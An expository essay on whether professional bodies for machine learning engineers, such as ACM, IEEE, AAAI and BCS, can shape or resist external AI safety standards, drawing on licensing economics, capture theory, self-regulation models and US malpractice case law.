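# Whether professional bodies of machine learning engineers can shape or resist external safety standards

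## What a professional body is, and which ones cover machine learning engineers

A professional body is an organisation whose members are individual practitioners and which sets rules, standards or qualifications for them. Medicine, law and accounting have had such bodies for a century or more. Computing has several that are open to machine learning engineers, and the largest has hundreds of thousands of members. Machine learning engineers build, train and maintain software that learns from data, including the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Governments have begun to set safety requirements for that software. An external safety standard is a safety requirement set from outside the profession by a legislature, a regulator or a formal standards organisation. No known licensing law treats machine learning engineers as a profession of their own, so much of the evidence on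 whether their professional bodies can shape or resist such standards comes from older professions.

Suppose a law requires AI companies to test each powerful new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before releasing it. Engineers will choose the tests, run them and write up the results. If many of those engineers belong to an association, it could have commented on the draft bill and got the list of tests changed. Now that the law has passed, it could tell members that skipping a required test breaches their code of conduct. Or it could resist the law by campaigning for repeal or by advising members not to sign test reports they think are meaningless. The association's influence depends mostly on what an engineer stands to lose by ignoring it.

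### Organisations that resemble professional bodies

A trade association has firms as members. For example, the Frontier Model Forum is a group of leading AI developers that cooperate on safety, and when it comments on a bill, it speaks for companies. By contrast, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) says that an employer can subscribe to its content, but only a person can join, vote or hold office.

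Unions also have individual members, but they mainly deal with pay and conditions and do not normally test competence. Certification companies sell examinations. Amazon and Google, for example, each certify machine learning engineers on their own cloud platforms, and those who pass get a credential without joining a profession. Standards organisations write technical documents. The best known, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has national standards bodies as its members, so it cannot expel an engineer for bad work.

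Real organisations mix these roles. IEEE is both a professional body and a standards organisation, and its *At a Glance* lists 1,144 active standards and about a thousand more projects in development. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, is a body of individuals, but its *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* also provide for institutional members, each of which nominates one person to be a member. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT (the British Computer Society), is partly a certification business. Its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to August 2025 gives the income of the subsidiary that sells professional certificates and assesses apprentices as £12.6 million, against £21.9 million for the whole group. A body that earns money this way has a commercial reason to welcome outside rules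 that require qualifications, so any support it gives them may be partly commercial.

### The ladder of legal power

Professional bodies differ a great deal in how much law stands behind them. It helps to think of a ladder with four rungs.

| Rung | What the law does | What an expelled person loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary society | Nothing beyond the ordinary law of associations | Membership, access to events, some reputation | ACM |
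| Chartered register | Empowers a body, in Britain usually by Royal Charter, to assess people and list those who pass | The chartered status and the place on the list | Chartered IT Professional (BCS) |
| Protected title | Forbids unregistered people to use a title, though they may still do the work | The right to use the title | Architect in the UK |
| Compulsory licence | Forbids the work itself to anyone without permission | The right to do the work | Medicine in the United States |

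Most people who work as engineers in Britain need no permission from the Engineering Council, although the Council describes itself in its *Annual Report and Financial Accounts 2025* as the UK's regulatory body for the engineering profession. It controls a set of titles, of which Chartered Engineer is the best known. This kind of registration is certification, which attests to competence but doesn't stop unregistered people from doing the work.

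Machine learning engineering has few of the features of a regulated profession. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) draws on the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's comparison of AI development with medicine to point out that software engineering requires no licence and that ACM and IEEE have no power over how their members practise. The paper asks on whom a government could impose professional standards if the people who build these systems do not form a regulated profession. A doctor who loses a licence cannot simply move to another hospital, whereas an engineer whom ACM expels can go on training models for the same employer.

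### ACM, IEEE, AAAI and BCS

ACM is a voluntary society. According to *New role* (Crick, 2026), which Crick wrote on becoming its secretary and treasurer, ACM had 103,009 members in the 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States, with 37 special interest groups and some 250 conferences and workshops a year. Under the ACM bylaws, a professional member needs only a bachelor's degree or two years of full-time experience in computing, and there is no examination.

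ACM can discipline members who break its Code of Ethics, and its Committee on Professional Ethics adjudicates complaints. Under the procedures in force in 2022, a complaint first went through a screening by the committee's chair and a preliminary inquiry. A member who disputed the proposed penalty could have a hearing before ACM's governing Council, where a finding needed the votes of three quarters of all Council members. (Appeals now go to a separate Appeals Committee.) Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals, to suspension and expulsion. All of them affected only the member's dealings with ACM. The leadership could also decline or defer a complaint that was already the subject of legal action or a government investigation, such as a regulator's inquiry into a missed safety test.

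ACM seldom uses these powers. In 2023 Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reported five to ten complaints a year under the Code, of which two to five were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Complaints about publications, such as plagiarism, ran at about a hundred a year, with some 35 actionable. In June 2021 the Council did vote unanimously to revoke a computer engineering professor's membership for repeated violations, according to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM. But a few investigations a year is very little policing for a society of about 100,000 people, and most of ACM's disciplinary work concerns papers, which matter far more to academics than to engineers at companies.

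IEEE is the largest of the four. IEEE (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had reached 500,000 members, including power, communications and biomedical engineers as well as people in computing. Its bylaws let it censure, suspend or expel a member for breaking its code of ethics, but as with ACM, the penalty applies only within the organisation. IEEE differs from the others in its standards work, which gives engineers a way to write technical rules that a government may later cite.

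Of the four bodies, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the closest to machine learning in subject and the least like a regulator. It calls itself a scientific society, founded in 1979 and devoted to understanding intelligent behaviour and its embodiment in machines. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) reports that it had revenue of $5.07 million in 2024 and has fewer than 50 staff. Its annual conference drew 10,000 people to Singapore in 2026, according to Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026). The same interview describes its main recent contribution to public debate, a 17-chapter report on the future of AI research, which 25 researchers wrote with help from a survey of 475 people. AAAI could exclude a member from the society and its conferences, which could hurt a researcher who needs to publish but would mean little to someone who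 runs safety tests inside a company.

BCS has more formal standing, because it holds a Royal Charter and keeps professional registers. It had 69,691 members on 31 August 2025, slightly fewer than a year before, and 13,447 of them were students. Its code of conduct, last approved in June 2022 (BCS, 2022), requires members to report any breach by another member, and a breach can lead to expulsion. Its main register is for Chartered IT Professionals. Applicants must show evidence of technical skill at set levels, of leadership and decision-making, and of attention to ethical questions, and they must later revalidate to prove that they are still current. The six specialisms include cyber security and data and analytics but not artificial intelligence, although BCS says in *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* that the standard now recognises AI expertise. A machine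 learning engineer in Britain can therefore become chartered, but as an IT professional rather than an AI specialist.

### A neighbouring field: cyber security in the UK

Cyber security, like machine learning, is a young, fast-changing field whose practitioners come from many backgrounds, but in Britain it has its own professional register. The UK Cyber Security Council began work as an independent body in March 2021 and then received a Royal Charter. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this made it the only body able to charter individuals in the industry. The Council set a professional standard with three titles, Associate, Principal and Chartered, and started with two specialisms, governance and risk management, and secure system design. It left assessment to existing membership organisations. In the pilot, (ISC)² and the Chartered Institute of Information Security (CIISec) judged their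 own members' applications against the Council's standard.

Professional Security reported that the Engineering Council has since licensed CIISec to assess candidates for Chartered and Incorporated Engineer, so a security specialist can now seek recognition in either security or engineering.

On the ladder, the field has moved up one rung, from voluntary societies to a chartered register, with a single body in charge of the chartered title. That is further than machine learning has come as a specialism, but still some way short of a licence, since a company may hire an unregistered person to secure its network. The case is useful for machine learning mainly because it shows that one chartered body can set the standard while rival membership organisations apply it. A government that wanted a register of AI engineers could copy this arrangement without creating a profession from scratch.

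### External safety standards and the three responses to them

External safety standards vary in legal force. A statute, such as the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, binds directly. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them adversarially. Regulators issue rules under powers the law gives them. In 2023, for example, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which require providers of certain services offered to the public to carry out a security assessment. A formal technical standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, is optional until a contract or a law refers to it. Voluntary frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, have the least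 force.

A professional body can influence the text of an external safety standard, make compliance a duty of its members, or resist the standard.

A professional body can have influence without legal power if it has expertise and access. In one of several examples in the BCS annual report, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted on AI Management Essentials, a tool for firms to check their own handling of AI. Members of BCS specialist groups reviewed the tool and recommended improvements for small and medium-sized firms. This is BCS's own account, and it is better evidence that BCS had access to the department than that its advice had an effect. BCS also lobbies for more outside regulation. It wants the government to require AI practitioners to be professionally registered, ideally chartered, and to align British rules with the EU's AI Act.

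In *Trustworthy Technology*, a 2025 report, BCS calls for registration to be an essential condition of every public-sector technology post, including those held by contractors. That would turn a voluntary register into something like a licence for government work and give BCS more power. The report relies on a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults, of whom 82% agreed that people in high-impact AI roles should hold chartered or registered status. BCS commissioned the poll and would gain from the policy, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing that someone else should register. Asked who should be responsible for standards in IT, 50% chose an independent professional body and 46% the government, so the public does not seem to regard the profession as a substitute for the state.

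Under the BCS code, members must know and comply with the legislation that applies to their work, so a new AI statute covering that work becomes part of their professional duty without any vote by the institute. But the code governs individuals and expressly does not cover the nature of the business, while AI statutes mostly place duties on firms. If a company decides to skip a required test, it may be unclear which member, if any, has broken the code. When an employer's instructions conflict with a member's professional judgement, the code requires the member to point out the likely risks and consequences, but not to refuse.

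ACM's code (ACM, 2018) leaves more room for resistance. Computing professionals must follow laws and regulations "unless there is a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise". They should challenge rules they judge unethical, if possible through existing channels first, and anyone who breaks a rule must accept responsibility for it. The code thus lets individuals act on their conscience. To resist a standard collectively, a professional body would have to lobby against it, sue, publish a milder standard and hope the government accepted it instead, or get its members to withhold their work.

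Withholding work is the most forceful of these, and its power depends on licensing. Where the law reserves sign-off (a named person's formal approval of a system) to licensed people, a profession can stop a project by refusing to sign. Computing bodies can't do this, because a company can give the test report to a non-member instead. BCS estimates that well over a million people work directly in IT in the UK, so even if all its members, including students, worked there, they would make up less than 7% of the workforce. Specialists at a leading AI laboratory may well have leverage over their employer because they are hard to replace, whether or not they belong to a professional body.

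## What theory predicts about when a profession helps or blocks outside rules

Specialists who can bargain for themselves may have little need for a professional body, but their customers may need one. People who buy skilled work often cannot tell good from bad until it is too late, and economists have used that problem to justify minimum standards since the 1970s. Their models also predict that a profession with the power to write its own standards will tend to set competence standards too high and safety standards too low.

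### Standards of competence

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. His example was used cars, but the reasoning also applies to services. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, sellers will not work for less than their own quality, and customers value work at one and a half times its quality. If customers could see quality, a seller of quality 1.2 could charge anything from 1.2 to 1.8, and the average sale would produce a gain of half a unit. But customers know only the average quality on offer. At a price of 1, only sellers between 0 and 1 come forward, so the average quality is 0.5 and customers will pay at most 0.75. At 0.75, the better sellers leave, and customers will pay only about 0.56. Whatever the price, customers will pay at most three quarters of it, so nobody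 trades.

If a rule now bars sellers below a certain quality, and customers outnumber sellers, the price rises to whatever customers will pay. With a minimum quality of two thirds, the average quality on offer is 1.33 and the price is 2.0, which is just enough to keep the best seller in the market.

| Minimum quality | Sellers who trade | Price | Total gain, as a share of the maximum | Profit of a seller of quality 1.8 |
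|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No sales | 0% | 0 |
| 2/3 | 67% | 2.0 | 89% | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 2.625 | 44% | 0.825 |

Raising the minimum quality from two thirds to 1.5 halves the total gain and shuts out most of the sellers who had been trading. But the sellers who still qualify do better, and the seller of quality 1.8 earns four times as much. If those who qualify also set the minimum, they will want it higher than it should be.

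Hayne Leland modelled the general case in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979). He found that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of markets, and that a profession setting its own is likely to set them too high. The blog Healthcare Economist's summary of the model adds that a profession can also set them too low, and that Leland thought certification would probably serve everyone better than licensing. This fits the example, where sellers of quality 0.5 could keep working at a low price if customers could see a certificate of quality.

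Other economists doubt even the basic case for a minimum standard. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the lemons problem is common but concluded that it cannot by itself justify licensing, since a minimum standard may or may not help. Jonathan Berk of Stanford and his co-author went further in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, where a new minimum standard lowers overall welfare because it reduces the supply of skill. Berk explains in an account published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that prices are lower when customers know some practitioners are charlatans, which already compensates customers for the risk. Forcing the charlatans out removes competitors and raises prices. Berk and Akerlof disagree about what happens without a standard, since in Akerlof's example sales stop entirely and no customer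 gets the lower price.

The lemons argument looks fairly weak for machine learning engineers. A company that hires one can set a coding test, look at past work and dismiss anyone who performs badly. It knows much more about the engineer than a patient knows about a surgeon. The people who cannot judge the engineer's work are mostly those the finished system affects, and they did not hire the engineer.

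### Standards of safety

When the harm falls on outsiders, members have the opposite incentive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety test costs members 10 in time and delay, prevents expected harm of 100 to strangers, and saves members 2 by protecting their reputation. Society gains 92 from the test but members lose 8, so a body that puts its members first will oppose it. The test would become worthwhile for members if the law made them bear more than 8% of the harm to strangers, through fines or damages.

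A professional body's position on an outside rule depends largely on who its members are. A company that must delay a product bears most of the cost of a test, while the engineers it employs may gain paid work from a law that requires more testing. Engineers who own shares in the company also bear some of that cost. So a professional body of engineers could support a testing law that a trade association of their employers opposes. It would be least likely to support a rule that made its own members personally liable for a bad test. BCS's campaign for compulsory registration also fits the theory, because registration restricts who may do the work and adds no cost for BCS members who are already registered.

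### Capture and control over work

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) describes how industries and occupations try to use the power of the state for their own benefit. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly in its favor. An industry can ask the state for money, control over who may enter, rules that hold back substitutes, or fixed prices. Stigler thought industries usually do better with entry control than with money, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. He hypothesized that every occupation with enough political power will seek to control entry. Voters tolerate this because learning about each rule and fighting it isn't worth the effort.

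One of Stigler's tests used truck weight limits, which could pass for road protection and which every American state had in the early 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railway journeys were long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. Limits were also looser where roads were better, as one would expect if they were meant to protect the highways. Economic interests and the public interest both helped to explain these limits, which makes capture hard to spot from the text of a rule.

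This idea is usually called capture, meaning that a rule-making body comes to serve those it regulates, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". The best-known objection comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that the theory fits trucking and occupational licensing, but finds that it has trouble with the environmental, health and safety rules that were multiplying when Stigler wrote. A licence for machine learning engineers is the kind of rule that capture theory explains best, while a law requiring companies to test powerful models is closer to the kind it explains badly. Capture is therefore a better argument against letting engineers design their own licence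 than against testing laws.

Stigler also noted that some occupations, such as domestic service, are very hard to close to newcomers. Machine learning may be more like domestic service than medicine in this respect, because people can learn it from free courses and published papers and do it from almost any country.

Sociologists have focused more on the work itself. Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), described occupations as rivals for jurisdiction, the recognised right to define a type of problem and deal with it. They compete for it in the law, before the public and in the workplace, and one occupation's gain is often another's loss. Eliot Freidson, in *Profession of Medicine* (1970), argued that control over the technical content of its work distinguishes a profession from other occupations. The state can decide how doctors are paid and organised without taking that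 control from them.

If Freidson is right, a profession will resist outside rules more strongly when they replace its members' judgement. Engineers have little reason to fight a law that demands "adequate" testing of AI models, because they still decide what adequate means. They have more reason to fight a law that lists the tests and the pass marks. The main difficulty with applying this theory to AI is that Freidson modelled it on doctors, whose technical judgement other occupations rarely overrule. An engineer in an AI company may design the tests, but a manager can cancel them, so much of the engineers' control over their work belongs to their employer.

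### Self-regulation under threat

In self-regulation, a group writes and enforces rules for its own members. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) describes forms ranging from private arrangements that make no use of legal rules to systems where the state enforces rules it has delegated. Models of self-regulation are mostly about whether a body will police its own members and what difference a government in the background makes.

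*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models bodies such as the National Association of Securities Dealers, to which the US government delegated part of the policing of financial markets. A client gives money to an agent, and only the agent sees how the investment turned out, so an agent who has done well can report a poor result and keep the difference. To prevent this, the client can leave the agent a generous share of good results or rely on investigations, and the likelier an investigation, the smaller the share needs to be. Agents as a group therefore earn more when their body investigates rarely, even though they compete for clients. In the model, the body chooses fewer investigations than clients would want.

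The threat of government enforcement improves matters because the body then does just enough to keep the government out. Suppose the government wants 20% of poor results investigated and will make up any shortfall itself. If the body investigates 12%, government inspectors will investigate the other 8%, at higher cost. A body that acts first is therefore better off investigating the full 20% itself.

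*Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Silvester van Koten, 2018) predicts that a professional body will leave all the regulatory work to the government if the government can't see what the body really does. Because the body could announce a strict regime and apply a lax one, the government has no reason to trust the announcement and investigates at its own full rate, so the body gains nothing by making an effort. Van Koten's laboratory experiments, in which people played the two sides for real incentives, supported this prediction. As a remedy, he proposes that the state need only check that the body carries out its announced policy, and punish it if it doesn't.

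In both models the people at risk are clients, who chose the agent and can hire another. Strangers harmed by an AI system have no such choice, so a body of engineers would have even less reason to be strict.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) gives the best-known practical advice on combining the two kinds of regulation. It recommends a pyramid of responses, with persuasion at the bottom and harsher, less often used measures further up. The regulator escalates when a firm cheats and relents when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the harsher the measures at the top, the less often the regulator will need them. One middle level is enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules, the government ratifies them, and public inspectors step in when private enforcement fails. They also want citizen groups to take part, because regulators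 who cooperate closely with an industry may be captured by it.

Ayres and Braithwaite had firms in mind, but the idea transfers easily to professional bodies. ACM or BCS could write rules for how members test AI models, a government could approve them, and an inspector could act if the body failed to discipline a member who broke them. The threat of government action has to be believable, and it can return after a government seems to have given it up. Ayres and Braithwaite recount how the US workplace safety agency tried self-regulation between 1982 and 1984 and never expanded the experiments. The agency imposed no civil penalties above $100,000 in Ronald Reagan's first term as president but 57 in his second.

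Critics think Ayres and Braithwaite were too hopeful. According to *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, they do not take the many subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough, so their techniques are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. Manns (2023) cites an article by Krawiec on enforced self-regulation, which argued that banks abused the flexibility regulators gave them to assess their own risks and capital needs. However, Braithwaite says in *Responsive Regulation*, a later web page that shares the book's title, that regulators should also build on strengths, since industry leaders can raise standards and then pull the laggards up. A professional body might do this well, because its most expert members usually write its standards.

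### Arguments about AI developers

Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that AI developers are not yet a profession in the way doctors are, and identifies four differences between them.

Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and the law requires them to put the patient first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and in a private company they and their employer answer to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of defining good practice, whereas developers come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and later codes came in response to atrocities such as Nazi human experiments. Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, including ethics committees, professional boards and accreditation, while an AI team that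 promises "fairness" must decide for itself what that requires. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the right to practise, and most developers face nothing comparable.

Mittelstadt suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with systems built for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He also wants AI ethics to shift its focus from individuals to organisations, because focusing on individuals draws attention to unethical people and away from unethical business models. These proposals are in tension, since licensing would place more responsibility on individuals. A government could do both, just as it regulates both hospitals and doctors, but with limited time it would have to choose which to do first.

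One reply to Mittelstadt is that his four differences may exist because AI is a younger field than medicine. Medicine acquired many of its safeguards after scandals, and AI could do the same. The law has also changed since 2019, when he wrote that AI had no unified regulatory framework. The EU's AI Act now imposes binding duties, but mostly on companies, so individual developers are about as unaccountable as they were then.

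Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt are a little more hopeful. In their chapter, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance*, they accept that professional norms can play only a limited role and are certainly not enough. But they see these norms as a "reservoir of contextual norms" that could support other ways of holding people to account. For example, an employer could write a professional code into its contracts, or a court could use it as evidence of what competent engineers usually do. This depends on courts and employers choosing to use the norms, which the profession doesn't control. Gasser and Schmitt also concede that "AI", "profession" and "professional ethics" have no settled meaning, which makes it hard to say whose norms these are.

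Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, argue that a real profession would solve a problem that guidelines can't. A developer who notices that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities wants an ethical product but wants even more to keep the job. If the developer objects, the company can find someone else. They call this a social dilemma because society would be best off if every developer refused such work, but each one has too much to lose by refusing.

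Their argument is verbal, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose each engineer counts the harm from the tool as a loss of 3 and losing the job as a loss of 10. An engineer who refuses alone loses the job, and a replacement finishes the tool anyway, for a total loss of 13. Going along brings a loss of only 3. If everyone refuses, the company has to drop the tool and nobody loses anything. A shared code may then be enough, because it assures each engineer that the others will refuse too. But if the company offers a bonus of 5 to anyone who works on the tool while the others refuse, that engineer gains 2 overall. The code then fails unless the penalty for breaking it is greater than 2, as losing a licence would be.

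Strümke and colleagues propose a compulsory licence for everyone who develops medium-risk or high-risk AI. National organisations would keep the registers and write the code of ethics. The researchers think licensing would also free companies from the competitive pressure to build unethical products, since no developer would build them.

They raise several objections themselves. Nobody has settled who counts as an AI developer, rival organisations might publish conflicting codes, and large technology companies might "support" a friendly organisation in order to shape its code. They answer that these conditions should be changed and are not reasons to give up. They also argue that law alone is too slow for AI, but professional codes can be slow too. ACM's current code dates from 2018.

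A harder problem for their proposal is that the profession would write the code without interference from legislators. Leland's model predicts that members would make entry too difficult, and the model by DeMarzo and his co-authors predicts that they would enforce the rules too gently. Another problem is that engineers who could refuse to build a discriminatory tool could also refuse to sign a safety report that the law requires, and the company could not replace them in either case.

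### Five conditions

Whether a profession helps or blocks outside rules should depend on five of its features, which concern discipline, power, incentives, the state and employers.

1. Who controls discipline. A body whose members judge each other will tend to be lenient, and its investigations can protect members in a less obvious way. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that they can crowd out the penalty of a damaged reputation and leave clients worse off. The body also has to make its rules stick. Gehrig and Jost argue that firms which cannot prove their quality one by one may have reason to set a joint minimum standard, but that their club must then enforce it credibly against any member who departs from it. That is probably harder for a society as large and scattered as ACM. Outside checks help. The Tuck School of Business'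 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports that the more successful industry programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

2. Whether the body can stop someone practising. This power amplifies whatever the body already wants. With it, a body can force a reluctant member to follow a safety standard or organise a refusal that stops a project. Without it, the body can do little more than advise. Even a body that wants to punish may hesitate, because sanctions that one group of competitors imposes on another can break antitrust law.

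3. Who bears the cost and who bears the harm. If members pay for a safety rule and strangers benefit, expect resistance. If members earn fees or jobs from the rule, expect support, possibly for more of it than the public needs. For machine learning engineers the answer will vary from rule to rule, since employers bear much of the cost of testing and a personal penalty would fall on the engineers.

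4. Whether an outside regulator can take over. The threat works only if the regulator has the legal power and the expertise to do the job, and can see what the body is really doing. If few people outside the leading AI companies understand the newest models, a threat to take over their testing may not be very convincing.

5. Whether members are independent or work for a few employers. A doctor in private practice can turn away one patient and keep the rest, while an employee who refuses is refusing the only client they have. A body made up of such employees may end up repeating what their employers think, or may lose members who fear for their jobs. Concentration also makes the body less necessary to the state. If a handful of companies employ most of the engineers who train the most capable models, a government can reach nearly all of them by regulating the companies.

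## What court decisions and statutes show about professions that escape outside rules

Professions in the United States have used several legal means to shield their members from outside rules. Courts have let them decide what counts as carelessness, Congress has narrowed a rule they disliked, and states have given them the power to regulate themselves. Courts and legislatures have also limited each of these protections.

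### Custom as the measure of care

Someone who sues for negligence must ordinarily show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The jury decides what was reasonable, and it can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners then supplied radios that could pick up weather warnings, but the court still faulted the tugs' owner for sending them out without working ones.

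Doctors and lawyers have traditionally had better protection because, under the customary standard of care, courts judge them by what their peers usually do, whether or not the court finds that practice reasonable. *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) explains that jurors may decide what the custom was and whether the defendant followed it, but not whether it was sensible. An expert witness normally has to describe the custom, and saying only "I would have done it differently" is not enough. Where competent practitioners disagree, a defendant who followed any accepted school of thought is safe. Where no custom exists, a defendant cannot have departed from it. Jurors can do without an expert only for blunders that anyone would recognise, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient.

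Suppose a safety test for an AI model costs $50,000 and has a one in ten chance of preventing $5 million of harm. A jury applying reasonable care would probably call it careless to skip the test, since it prevents $500,000 of expected harm. But if courts judge engineers by professional custom and most developers skip the test, an engineer who skips it is not negligent. Under that rule, the profession could keep negligence law from requiring the test by not adopting it.

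This protection works only against lawsuits. If a legislature makes the test compulsory, an engineer can't answer the regulator by showing that nobody else runs it. Custom can also set a stricter standard than a jury would. If nearly all engineers ran the test, one who skipped it would be negligent even if a jury thought the test pointless. Choi therefore says the professional standard is neither higher nor lower than the ordinary one. A professional body that persuaded its members to adopt a demanding code could raise the legal standard for all of them.

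Courts have sometimes overruled medical custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap, harmless glaucoma test, although the undisputed custom was to skip it. Most states declined to follow that decision. Courts have moved further from custom on what doctors must tell patients about risks. By one count that Choi cites, 25 states and the District of Columbia judge disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know, while 23 still judge it by professional practice. Patients won 27% of disclosure claims in the first group and 17% in the second.

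A broader change may be under way. In 2024, members of the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved a new one on medical malpractice, according to the institute's notice *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). *Regarded as Competent* explains that the new test is what similar medical providers regard as competent, with custom as evidence of that, so doctors would still have a large say. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* quotes another provision, under which following an authoritative practice guideline can be enough to show that a provider met an acceptable standard. A medical society that writes such a guideline therefore helps its members defend themselves against malpractice claims. Two critics, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, object that patients who rely on a guideline do not get the same advantage. Aaron,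 Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, the article that the institute's notice introduces, warn doctors that many courts will for now continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice.

### Why US courts refuse to treat software work this way

In 1985 a hospital in New York agreed to pay more than $20,000 a month for a custom billing and accounting system. The system had many defects. After years of complaints, the hospital quietly bought a replacement and disconnected the old one in 1989. The supplier sued for breach of contract, and the hospital's counterclaims included one for "computer malpractice".

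In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), the US District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the hospital's malpractice claim because computer consultants did not meet the definition of a profession used by New York's highest court. That definition lists extensive formal training, a licence, a code of ethics stricter than the marketplace's, a system of discipline and a duty to put social responsibility before money. The judge reasoned that clients place special trust in professionals because licences and codes bind them, and that without such a code the trust is "unwarranted". The hospital could still sue for breach of warranty, but not for the fees it had paid during roughly the last 18 months of the contract.

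Nearly all other courts have agreed. New York's Appellate Division, in *Rosenblatt & Co. v. Davidge Data Systems Corp*, dismissed a similar claim because the state's courts do not recognise malpractice by computer consultants. Choi lists decisions rejecting such claims under the law of nine states. The leading exception is *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), in which a federal appeals court applied a professional standard to computer consultants from the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Later courts have distinguished that case on the ground that accountancy was already a profession.

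Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, predicts that this distinction will weaken. He argues that when software takes over a diagnosis, the programmer may be the last human in the causal chain, and courts will look for someone to hold responsible as they would a doctor. His prediction depends on no one else being involved, but as long as a hospital chooses the software and a doctor signs the notes, a patient has someone easier to sue.

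Losing the professional's protection has done software developers very little harm, because they have other protection. Their contracts disclaim responsibility, and under the economic loss rule courts generally refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses. In 2020 Choi described the result as close to general immunity. Recognition as a profession would open software engineers to malpractice claims, which the economic loss rule does not ordinarily block and which a professional cannot escape by contract. They would therefore face more lawsuits than they do now. An association that only wanted to shield its members might do better not to seek recognition.

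### Choi's tests and AI modelling

Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks the courts have been looking at the wrong things. Medicine and law had little prestige and weak organisation when judges began deferring to their customs, so licences and codes cannot be what earned the deference. He proposes three tests that look at the work itself:

- the science is uncertain enough that practitioners must rely on judgement
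- serious harm sometimes follows even when they do the work competently
- society needs the service even when it goes badly

Surgery meets all three. Hairdressing does not, because hairdressers rarely injure anyone in the ordinary course of a haircut.

Courts can become less deferential to an occupation when its science improves. American courts once treated architects and engineers like doctors, but they now often let physicists, chemists and geologists testify about a faulty building. In 1953 a California court considered a roof with rafters 36 inches apart instead of the customary 24. It found a stress calculation that favoured the builder more persuasive than an architect's evidence of custom. Engineers lost some control over the standard of care because outsiders could check their calculations.

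Choi argued in 2020 that ordinary software development passes all three tests. His example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software relied on a single sensor and pushed two aircraft into dives that killed 346 people. A jury free to judge reasonableness might well condemn that design, because engineers are supposed to avoid single points of failure in safety-critical systems. Under customary care, the jury would instead ask whether the developers had followed the formal standard for aviation software and the informal practices of their specialty, and it might have to excuse a design that shocked people outside the industry.

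Engineers' professional status could also protect their employers, even though the companies are not professionals themselves, if courts accepted an argument made by Choi. When a product injures someone, courts often ask whether the manufacturer could have chosen a reasonable design that was safer. Choi argues that a court could not ask this about a software company without second-guessing the same decisions it was leaving to the engineers.

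AI modelling is a closer case. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, notes that much of the work is routine or follows established mathematics, and that engineers often reuse other people's software and data. But they choose a model's structure and training settings largely by trial and error, so the work still depends on judgement. Harm is also unavoidable, because a model only approximates the world and some of its mistakes will hurt people. Choi thinks both points favour treating AI modellers as professionals for now, though less strongly than for software developers. Errors in AI systems are easier to measure than bugs in ordinary code, so agreed standards may follow. The ordinary standard of reasonable care would then be enough, as it increasingly is for engineers.

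AI modelling fails his test of social need because, when he wrote, most people could do without deep learning and many AI services merely improved something that already existed. He also doubted that courts should trust an occupation to govern itself when some of its leaders were warning that its products could threaten human society. He compared AI to early aviation, which a 1938 summary of American law classed as ultrahazardous because pilots could not fully control aircraft, crashes did serious harm, and air travel was not yet common or essential. Aircraft operators therefore had to pay for the damage whether or not they had been careless.

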